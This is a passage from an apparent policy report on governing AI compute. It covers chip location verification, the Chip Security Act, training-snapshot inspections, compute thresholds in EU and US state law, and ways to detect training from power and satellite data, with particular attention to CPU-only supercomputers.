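where *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Internet signals manage about two-thirds of that, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in four milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 kilometers, and probably within 400. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

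A slow reply proves much less because indirect routes and network congestion also add delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. Using several landmarks narrows the location, since each one places the chip inside a circle and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), this method accepted a cloud computer's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false ones. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but hardly Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen.

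Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a chip in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. This method worked up to 100 percent of the time in small-scale tests.

Chipmakers could add timed replies to many existing AI chips with a software update. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a program on customers' servers that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with Nvidia's three latest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs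 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is at most a few percent of the world's AI computing capacity. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it hasn't given a start date.

A system like this depends on the manufacturer to install the keys and keep the software up to date. No American company could do that for the LX2 processors in LineShine. Tracking their location would also be pointless, since LineShine is already known to be in Shenzhen.

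### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced chips to use a method of detecting smuggling. The Commerce Department could accept timed replies, regular audits at the buyer's site, or statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for.

The bill's coverage has narrowed. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) originally defined the covered chips by their export-control entries and made no exception for CPUs. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) still starts from entry 3A090 and related entries, but excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs "or similar products". It also excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers.

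Under the 2026 wording, Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ could fall under 3A090 because of its performance and still need no location check. An American copy of the LX2 would probably be exempt too, although the government could argue that a chip with 304 matrix engines is "similar" to a GPU. This deliberate gap in the definition spares makers of ordinary servers a lot of trouble, but it also exempts the kind of CPU that is most useful for AI.

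Industry's main objection has been that the technology isn't ready. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says staff at Nvidia, an SIA member, privately told him the company could implement the mechanisms, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement in November greatly weakens the objection. The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031.

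Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the bill is too weak. The audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knows the schedule could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to. Rehman claims no legal experience, but both points are clear from the bill's text. Without the optional record, the bill would produce many separate checks on exporters but no chip register.

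The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, so the exemption for CPUs could still change. If the bill passes with the committee's deadlines, the Commerce Department will have a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version.

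Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. It would raise the same question about CPUs, with higher stakes, because anyone with a listed processor would need a license to run it.

### Recording what a chip trains

A chip's location doesn't show what its owner is doing with it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check whether anyone has used AI chips for a training run that breaks an agreed rule. Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind. The scheme has three parts:

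1. From time to time, built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can read later.
2. Developers keep a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their snapshots. The developer has to show that each snapshot came from a declared run, and inspectors can repeat short stretches of the training to check the record.

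Inspectors can catch a large violation by looking at a small share of the chips, because a single unexplained snapshot is enough. Suppose a violator uses *K* chips, inspectors examine a share *f* of all registered chips, and an examined chip has a probability *q* of holding a usable snapshot of the illegal run. The chance of catching the violator is roughly

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*K*.

If a register lists one million chips and an illegal run used 1,000 of them, each holding a snapshot, then inspecting 1,000 chips (0.1 percent of the register) gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot. Inspecting 3,000 raises the chance to 95 percent, or to 78 percent if only half the chips in the run hold a snapshot. Inspectors can spread the work over several months, as long as the snapshots stay on the chips.

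The formula holds only if every chip in the run is on the register. If half of the 1,000 chips are unregistered, 3,000 inspections again give a 78 percent chance, even when every chip holds a snapshot. If all of them are unregistered, the chance is zero. A violator would choose unregistered chips, so a register that is 99 percent complete may be much less than 99 percent effective. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, and 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 training operations in about a month at 40 percent utilization. Shavit therefore also wanted to monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

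LineShine has about the same 16-bit capacity as those 10,000 missing H100s. If its CPUs weren't on the register, inspectors would never select one, however many chips they examined. Adding the CPUs to the register would require new software as well as new entries. Models trained on LineShine are split between HBM and ordinary memory, so the snapshots would have to cover both.

More ambitious designs would put a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip to enforce rules directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strong versions would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could trust the chip wherever it was. These designs would still have no effect on chips that lack the added processor.

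### The draft treaty's 16-H100 limit

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, countries would place under monitoring any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. The low limit is meant to make it hard to assemble a large hidden cluster from small ones.

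The draft defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits designed mainly for AI computations, such as GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators. It adds that the term may also include hardware originally designed for other purposes that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

The LX2 probably doesn't meet the main part of this definition, because its builders designed it for scientific simulation as well as AI. The addition about repurposed hardware fits it well, since researchers have already trained AI models on LineShine. At 16-bit speed, 66 LX2s match 16 H100s, so a single LineShine cabinet, which holds 512 LX2s, would have nearly eight times the computing power the limit allows.

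If China joined, the treaty could also legally cover LineShine, which no American export rule can do. But the word "may" leaves the decision on each type of processor to later negotiators. They would soon have to consider ordinary servers. By TPP, the US export score, it takes 84 Xeon 8592+ processors to exceed 16 H100s. That many would fill 42 two-processor servers, which fit in a couple of racks. Companies already run AI models on Xeons, so a negotiator could reasonably argue that these processors are repurposed AI hardware too.

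### What it would cost to add every server CPU

The simplest fix is to register all server CPUs. Manufacturers sell well over ten million servers a year, most with two processor sockets, so they probably sell roughly 20 to 25 million server CPUs a year. Annual sales of AI accelerators are probably between five and 15 million. Epoch AI estimated that the world's total stock of AI accelerators in January 2026 was equivalent to 15 million H100s. Adding CPUs might therefore triple or quadruple the number of new entries each year, which is a large increase but not an absurd one.

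Older machines are a larger problem. If servers stay in use for about five years, roughly 100 million CPUs are already in use, and nobody has a list of them. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, but server CPUs belong to banks, hospitals, universities and many small firms. Owners also resell them, move them between offices and throw them away. A register with that many owners would always contain many mistakes, and investigators would find it hard to tell whether a chip had been smuggled or its record was simply missing.

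Inspecting the CPUs would take less work than their number suggests. An illegal run with the capacity of 1,000 H100s would need about 5,200 Xeon 8592+ processors, so inspectors could check a smaller share of the total. They would need to inspect about 58,000 of 100 million CPUs to have a 95 percent chance of catching the run, compared with 45,000 of 15 million registered H100s. Both figures assume that every chip used in the run holds a snapshot.

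The snapshots themselves would be a much greater burden. Nearly everything in an AI accelerator's memory relates to a neural network, while a CPU's memory might hold medical records or a payroll. Under Shavit's scheme, a hospital might have to show an inspector where an unidentified piece of data came from. Few owners would accept this for machines not used for AI, and the benefit would be small because most server CPUs are slow at training.

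### Narrower tests for CPUs

A regulator could instead register only CPUs that have both a matrix engine and HBM. It could also set a performance floor, such as the TPP of 2,400 at which some data-center chips come under US export controls. The table applies both tests to four processors. The scores for the Chinese SW26010 Pro and the Japanese A64FX are based on the peak speeds of the machines that use them.

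| Processor | TPP | Matrix engine and HBM? | TPP of 2,400 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 (LineShine) | 3,859 or 7,680 | Yes | Yes |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 3,041 | No HBM | Yes |
| SW26010 Pro (new Sunway) | about 880 | No HBM | No |
| A64FX (Fugaku) | about 216 | No matrix engine | No |

The hardware test covers the LX2 and excludes nearly all ordinary servers. It would also cover Intel's Xeon Max, a specialised server CPU with both features. But designers could avoid the test by using another kind of fast memory, and a rule that names particular parts will probably go out of date as quickly as one that names GPUs.

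The performance floor doesn't depend on how a chip works. Its weakness is that it covers some widely used Xeons and would cover more each year as CPUs get faster. If regulators raised the floor to 4,800, it would no longer cover the Xeon, and it would cover the LX2 only if that chip's unconfirmed 8-bit speed is correct.

Both tests miss the new Sunway, whose 107,520 processors are individually slow but together match about 6,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A test of single chips could cover these processors only if its threshold were low enough to include a large share of the world's servers.

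Adding up the capacity of all the processors in a cluster works better, provided the limit is much higher than MIRI's. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, LineShine, the new Sunway and Fugaku would all have to register. A cluster would need about 2,600 Xeon 8592+ servers to reach the same limit, far more than most companies have. Large cloud data centers have that many, but they already keep careful inventories, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to deal with individually. The registry would then list sites instead of chips, and regulators would have to check the entries by inspecting sites and workloads.

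Many recent server CPUs from Intel and AMD already have a feature that would help: remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a machine has loaded. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. A hospital could use this to show, without revealing any patient's data, that a server was running its records system.

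Attestation works less well for software that can do many things. A fingerprint can confirm that a machine loaded a standard copy of Linux and PyTorch, but the owner could then train almost any model with them. Attestation also covers only the machines that an owner chooses to connect. Anyone relying on it has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and nobody has published the name of LineShine's.

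## Laws that count training operations

A law can avoid the problem of listing processors by attaching duties to the AI model instead of the machine. Laws in the European Union, California and New York do this by using a model's training compute to decide which developers must assess and report risks. Operations count the same whether they run on a GPU, a TPU or a CPU like LineShine's.

### The European threshold

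The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this presumption works. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

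A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate of the operations before the run begins. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable.

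These duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems is outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations. The two models that researchers have described training on LineShine, one for satellite images and one for the forces between atoms, would very probably be exempt at any size.

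The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Unlike US export controls, which depend on a Chinese builder needing American technology, the act affects a Chinese developer only if it wants European customers. If the Shenzhen center trained a large language model for use only in China, it would have no obligations to the Commission.

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the act, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)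 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and being questioned doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

### California and New York

The American states set their threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer that builds on an existing model has to count the earlier operations too.

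Whether a law mentions integer operations matters slightly for LineShine, whose processors are fastest in an 8-bit integer format. The EU act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained in integers could argue that its operations don't count, though few developers train that way today.

California's law puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

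New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026) describes the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March. The act has the same thresholds for training compute and revenue as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with the state's financial regulator and share the cost of running the scheme. Both states can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for later ones.

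Whatever chips it uses, a publicly funded supercomputing center could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties under the revenue test, because it sells very little. New York's original act came closer to covering such a center, since it classed developers as large if they had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A center with its own machine could have disputed how much that computing cost, but its lack of revenue would not have exempted it.

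### Two estimates for Fugaku-LLM

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It describes two. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For an ordinary large language model, this is approximately

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The hardware-based method starts from the machine:

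*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* the peak rate of each chip and *U* the utilization. The Commission writes of "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula can be used for CPUs. All operations count equally whatever their precision, unlike in the US export score, which gives longer numbers more weight. Changing the number format therefore doesn't change the count for a given model and data set.

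The architecture-based method gives 3.0 × 10^22 training operations for Fugaku-LLM, the Japanese language model trained on CPUs. That is well below the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model.

The hardware-based method needs more information. The team used 13,824 processors, each with a 16-bit peak of about 13.2 trillion operations a second. Suppose that training took 90 days at 2 percent utilization:

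13,824 × 7.78 million seconds × 13.2 trillion × 0.02 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22.

The two results agree because 90 days is roughly what the model's size implies at that utilization, so their agreement doesn't confirm either method. The example is more useful for showing what happens when the utilization figure is wrong.

| Method | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| Hardware, 2% utilization | 2.8 × 10^22 |
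| Hardware, 2.5% utilization | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Hardware, 50% utilization | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| Hardware, 100% utilization | 1.4 × 10^24 |

At 2 percent utilization, an error of half a percentage point changes the estimate by a quarter, which is most of the Commission's 30 percent margin. On a GPU cluster running at 40 percent, the same error would change it by about 1 percent. A more serious problem is that the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization in its own examples with Nvidia GPUs. As the 50 percent row shows, a developer who used that figure for Fugaku would get an answer 24 times too high and conclude that Fugaku-LLM had passed the 10^23 test.

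### Why the hardware method is fragile on CPUs

Utilization is easy to misread on a CPU. Operating systems normally report the share of time a processor is busy, and they count a core as busy even while it waits for data from memory. The formula uses the share of peak arithmetic performance achieved, which was 15.7 percent in the satellite-image training on LineShine. If an operator instead used a monitoring screen's reading of 100 percent busy, the estimate of training operations would be more than six times too high.

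The peak rate is uncertain too, because it depends on the clock speed. For Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, using the boost speed instead of the base speed raises the estimate by about 50 percent, more than the permitted error, unless the operator measures utilization against the same speed.

A program may also use both the matrix engine and the vector unit of a CPU core, which have very different peak rates. Dongarra describes programs on LineShine that interleave the two, with the matrix engine multiplying matrices while the vector unit handles irregular steps, such as part of the calculation that weighs words against one another in a language model. His report gives a matrix engine utilization of more than 40 percent for optimized calculations, not for a whole training run. Using 40 percent for the satellite-image model would overstate its training compute by a factor of two and a half.

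Developers can avoid most of these problems by measuring the rate a job sustains, since the formula uses *H* and *U* only as a product. But the usual way to measure that rate is to calculate the operations in one training step from the model's design and divide by the time the step took. The hardware method then relies on the architecture method and is no longer an independent check on it.

The architecture method's factor of six applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as BaGuaLu's, using the total number of parameters would greatly overstate the compute. The Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, avoids this error. The architecture method is still the better choice for a CPU-trained language model, because a developer knows the model's size and the amount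 of data much more precisely than the utilization of its processors.

### What supercomputing centers already record

Public supercomputing centers usually keep much of the information that the hardware method needs. Scientists apply for time by describing their project, the software they will run and the node-hours they need. A node-hour is one node in use for one hour. Reviewers judge the scientific case and often check whether the program runs efficiently on the center's machine, so the application may contain a measured speed.

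Once a project has its allocation, a program called a scheduler decides when each job runs and on which nodes. The scheduler's log normally records the user, the project, the number of nodes, and the start and end times. The center adds up each project's node-hours and subtracts them from its allocation. In the hardware formula, *N* and *L* come from the log, and *H* comes from the machine's specifications.

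The log can also rule out most projects even if their utilization is unknown, because no job can exceed 100 percent of peak. Each LineShine node can perform at most 1.7 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit formats, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs at least 5.8 million node-hours. In 8-bit integers, the minimum is about 1.4 million. One of the largest projects Dongarra describes, a search through ten trillion possible drug compounds, used about 463,000 node-hours (20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours), too few to reach 10^25 operations in either format.

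A center could search its log for projects above 1.4 million node-hours and ask only those users what they had trained. For each general-purpose model, the user would give the number of parameters and tokens, and the center would compare the compute estimated from those numbers with the node-hours. If a project had used ten times as many node-hours as its declared model needed, the user would have to explain the difference. The report could be short, because the Commission's notification requires an estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the developer reached it.

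Long training runs can be hard to find in a center's job logs. Many centers limit a single job to a day or so, so a long run appears as dozens of separate jobs. Adding up node-hours by project solves this unless users split the run between projects. The program's name may not help, since many AI jobs appear only as "python". Some records also lack detail, as Domke and colleagues found with Japan's K computer.

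The supercomputer's operator keeps the scheduler logs. At a university center, the operator and the model's developer are often different organizations, so the logs provide some check on what the developer declares. That check disappears when the center trains the model itself. Its administrators could delete entries or run jobs outside the scheduler, and an outsider would need separate evidence, such as the site's electricity use, to notice.

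### The US rule for large clusters

The European and state laws put their duties on the developer of a model. For a little over a year, the United States also had a rule for the owners of large computers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met three conditions:

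- its machines were in a single data center;
- the network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits a second;
- its theoretical peak for AI training was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second.

The order required owners of computing clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second to report each cluster's location and computing power. It also required reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the first limit would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

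LineShine meets the cluster rule's conditions for location and networking, with 1,600 gigabits a second for each node, but it is too slow to be covered. Its 8-bit integer peak is about 4.4 × 10^19 operations a second, less than half the limit, and its 16-bit peak is about a ninth of the limit. An American owner of the same machine would not have had to report it. The rule applied to CPUs as much as to GPUs, so the machine would have been exempt only because its speed is below the limit.

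The order didn't specify a precision for the 10^20 figure, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. Reaching the limit takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, half as many in 8-bit, and a quarter as many in 8-bit at Nvidia's advertised rate for matrices with many zeros. A larger LineShine would have reached it with about 52,000 nodes in 8-bit integers or 207,000 in 16-bit formats. Only the first is within the 100,000 nodes that the design reportedly allows. The phrase "for training AI" is a reason to use the 16-bit figure, because developers rarely train in integers.

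The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to settle some of the details in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have excluded the doubled rate for matrices with many zeros and raised the networking limit to 300 gigabits a second, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. The bureau expected the thresholds for models and clusters to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

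The order had a much lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. LineShine could perform that many in about 18 hours at the speed it sustained on the satellite-image model. Machines like LineShine could therefore easily train specialised models that governments might consider dangerous. The EU act wouldn't cover most of these models because they aren't general-purpose.

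### Is training compute a good measure of risk?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small new models outperform much larger old ones, so a fixed compute threshold soon misclassifies models. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

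*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts much of this but defends a threshold as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training, when nobody can yet test the model, and more compute tends to produce more capable models. Regulators can then use tests to decide what precautions a particular model needs.

That is a good defence of laws whose main duties are to assess and report risks. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem. The EU is better placed to deal with it than the American states because the Commission can designate such a model once it knows about it. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and that it might then need another law. From January 2027,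 a state department will review the definitions every year.

Hooker's objection also suggests that CPU-only machines could come to matter more. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, which LineShine could perform in 75 days. The state laws would no longer cover a new model of that capability, even though many more computers could train one.

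Another objection is that a model can improve after training by using more computation to answer each question. None of the three thresholds counts that computation. They do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, which partly answers the objection. But someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a large computer adds nothing to its training compute. This matters for LineShine, which is better suited to running models than to training them. A rule about clusters, like the one in Biden's order, would at least apply to the hardware regardless of its use.

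Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token generates five trillion tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters is trained on them. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the small model takes another 6 × 10^23. The total counted for the small model is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took 10^26.

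The larger model would be covered if its developer offered it in the EU, which makes this exclusion less serious. But a developer could keep the larger model for internal use and sell only the smaller one. California's law partly addresses this because it applies from the start of training and requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

All three laws also depend on developers to report their own figures, and the EU's margin for error lets a developer report a total under the threshold when the true total is over it. A developer can report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true total is 30 percent higher, at 1.04 × 10^25, and still have followed the guidelines. Such small errors do little harm, because a model just over the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. Hiding a run several times larger than the threshold would be much more serious, and regulators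 can't detect that from the developer's own calculations. California's yearly review must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, but the law doesn't yet give them a way to do so.

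## Checking what a computing site is doing

A regulator who wants to check a developer's figures needs evidence from the machine that did the training, and can get some of it without a list of chips. An outside observer can estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment and power supply. With the owner's permission, sensors on the power cables and the network can show what kind of program is running. Most of the recent research is about GPUs, but a CPU-only machine such as LineShine also produces heat, draws power and sends data between its nodes.

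### What satellites and permits show

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a big site needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers from this equipment. Its researchers look in satellite images for cooling units with fans, a row of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They then count and measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the total, they calculate the site's IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves use.

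One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

Other evidence also helps in estimating a site's power. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the generators' number and power. Grid operators announce large new connections, and contractors talk about their projects. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates based on different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

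The cooling model is less reliable than the Omaha example suggests. Based on product specifications, it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the other figure, but they had tuned the model on those comparisons, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

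Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. The researchers inferred that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia was running from colored blurs on the turning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They sometimes also use thermal images from drones.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that other public listings also vary in completeness, and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Sites below about 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and LineShine draws only 42 MW. The database also counts only AI chips,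 so it would show no AI capacity for LineShine even if researchers had measured all of the site's rooftop fans.

An owner can hide a data center better by building it underground or underwater than by keeping it small. Because such sites are possible, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. But few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and their employees might reveal the project. Suppliers' sales records could also reveal a hidden site, because data centers use many specialised components besides chips.

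### How much AI computing fits into 42 megawatts?

An observer who knows a site's power can set an upper limit on its AI capacity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so LineShine's 42 megawatts could supply about 30,000 H100s. However, LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of only about 11,000 H100s.

The ceiling depends heavily on the chip. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*. *Huawei Horinger* covers the Inner Mongolia site, whose first building also has 42 MW of IT power.

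| Hardware | H100-equivalents per MW | H100-equivalents in 42 MW |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine's LX2 (16-bit) | 260 | 11,000 |
| Huawei's Ascend, first building | 450 | 19,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 710 | 30,000 |
| Google's TPUs at Omaha, 2026 | 840 | 35,000 |
| Google's TPUs at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 2,290 | 96,000 |

The Huawei and Google figures compare 8-bit speeds. They would be similar at 16 bits, because these chips and the H100 all run about half as fast at that precision. LineShine's figure changes with precision. Its unconfirmed 8-bit speed equals that of 22,000 H100s, slightly more than the Huawei building gets from the same power.

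At 40 percent utilization, LineShine would need about nine months to perform 10^26 operations. The H100s would need about 14 weeks, and the 2028 mix of TPUs about a month. A regulator who knows only a site's power therefore has to assume it uses the most efficient chip the owner could have obtained. For a Chinese site in 2026, that might be Nvidia's H200, which is close to the H100 in speed and power use, so the equivalent of 30,000 H100s is a fair ceiling unless the owner has smuggled in newer chips.

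Regulators can use such a ceiling to rule out sites where even the best chips couldn't do a forbidden run on the available power. Sites with enough power for such a run need closer inspection, and CPU-only machines will often be among them because they use so much power for their AI capacity. Regulators also have to raise the ceiling as chips improve.

An observer needs to know whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only its computers. Epoch AI reports that a facility's total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than its IT power because of cooling and other overheads. A 42 MW grid connection would support only 28 to 35 MW of computers, and LineShine probably needs a connection of more than 50 MW.

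### What a site's electricity meter shows

Changes in a site's power use over time can reveal more than its maximum use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady industrial load that lasts from days to months, while inference (running finished models for users) rises and falls in daily and weekly cycles. An electricity company could probably tell the two apart with its ordinary meters.

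A supercomputing center would be harder to check. A busy center has a queue of jobs waiting, so it runs day and night whether the jobs are weather forecasts or language models.

A faster meter can pick up the rhythm of training. The processors calculate, exchange results and update the model, then start again, and their power use changes along the way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site's AI load as the sum of one main training run, several smaller ones and some fine-tuning:

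*P*(*t*) = *P*main(*t*) + Σ*P*small(*t*) + Σ*P*fine-tuning(*t*)

The detector has to distinguish this from the same site doing inference instead of the main run. The smaller runs make that harder because they have their own rhythms in the same frequency range. A physics simulation would probably be harder to tell from the main run than inference is, since it also repeats the same steps thousands of times.

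### Recognizing programs on a rack of CPUs

The most relevant experiment for CPU-only machines took place at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help supercomputer operators catch people who misuse their machines, such as researchers found mining cryptocurrency on a publicly funded system in 2014. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 nodes with Intel Xeon CPUs and recorded the current 120 times a second.

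They ran 12 test programs that imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each, and dropped two that finished too quickly. They divided the recordings into two-second windows and measured features of each window, such as variation and dominant frequencies. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify the program from four consecutive windows. The table shows how well the classifier performed when only one program was running.

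| Test program | Correct when the classifier named it | Share of its samples recognized |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MiniFE (equation solvers and plasma physics) | 100% | 100% |
| BT (fluid dynamics) | 94% | 97% |
| LU (fluid dynamics) | 89% | 100% |
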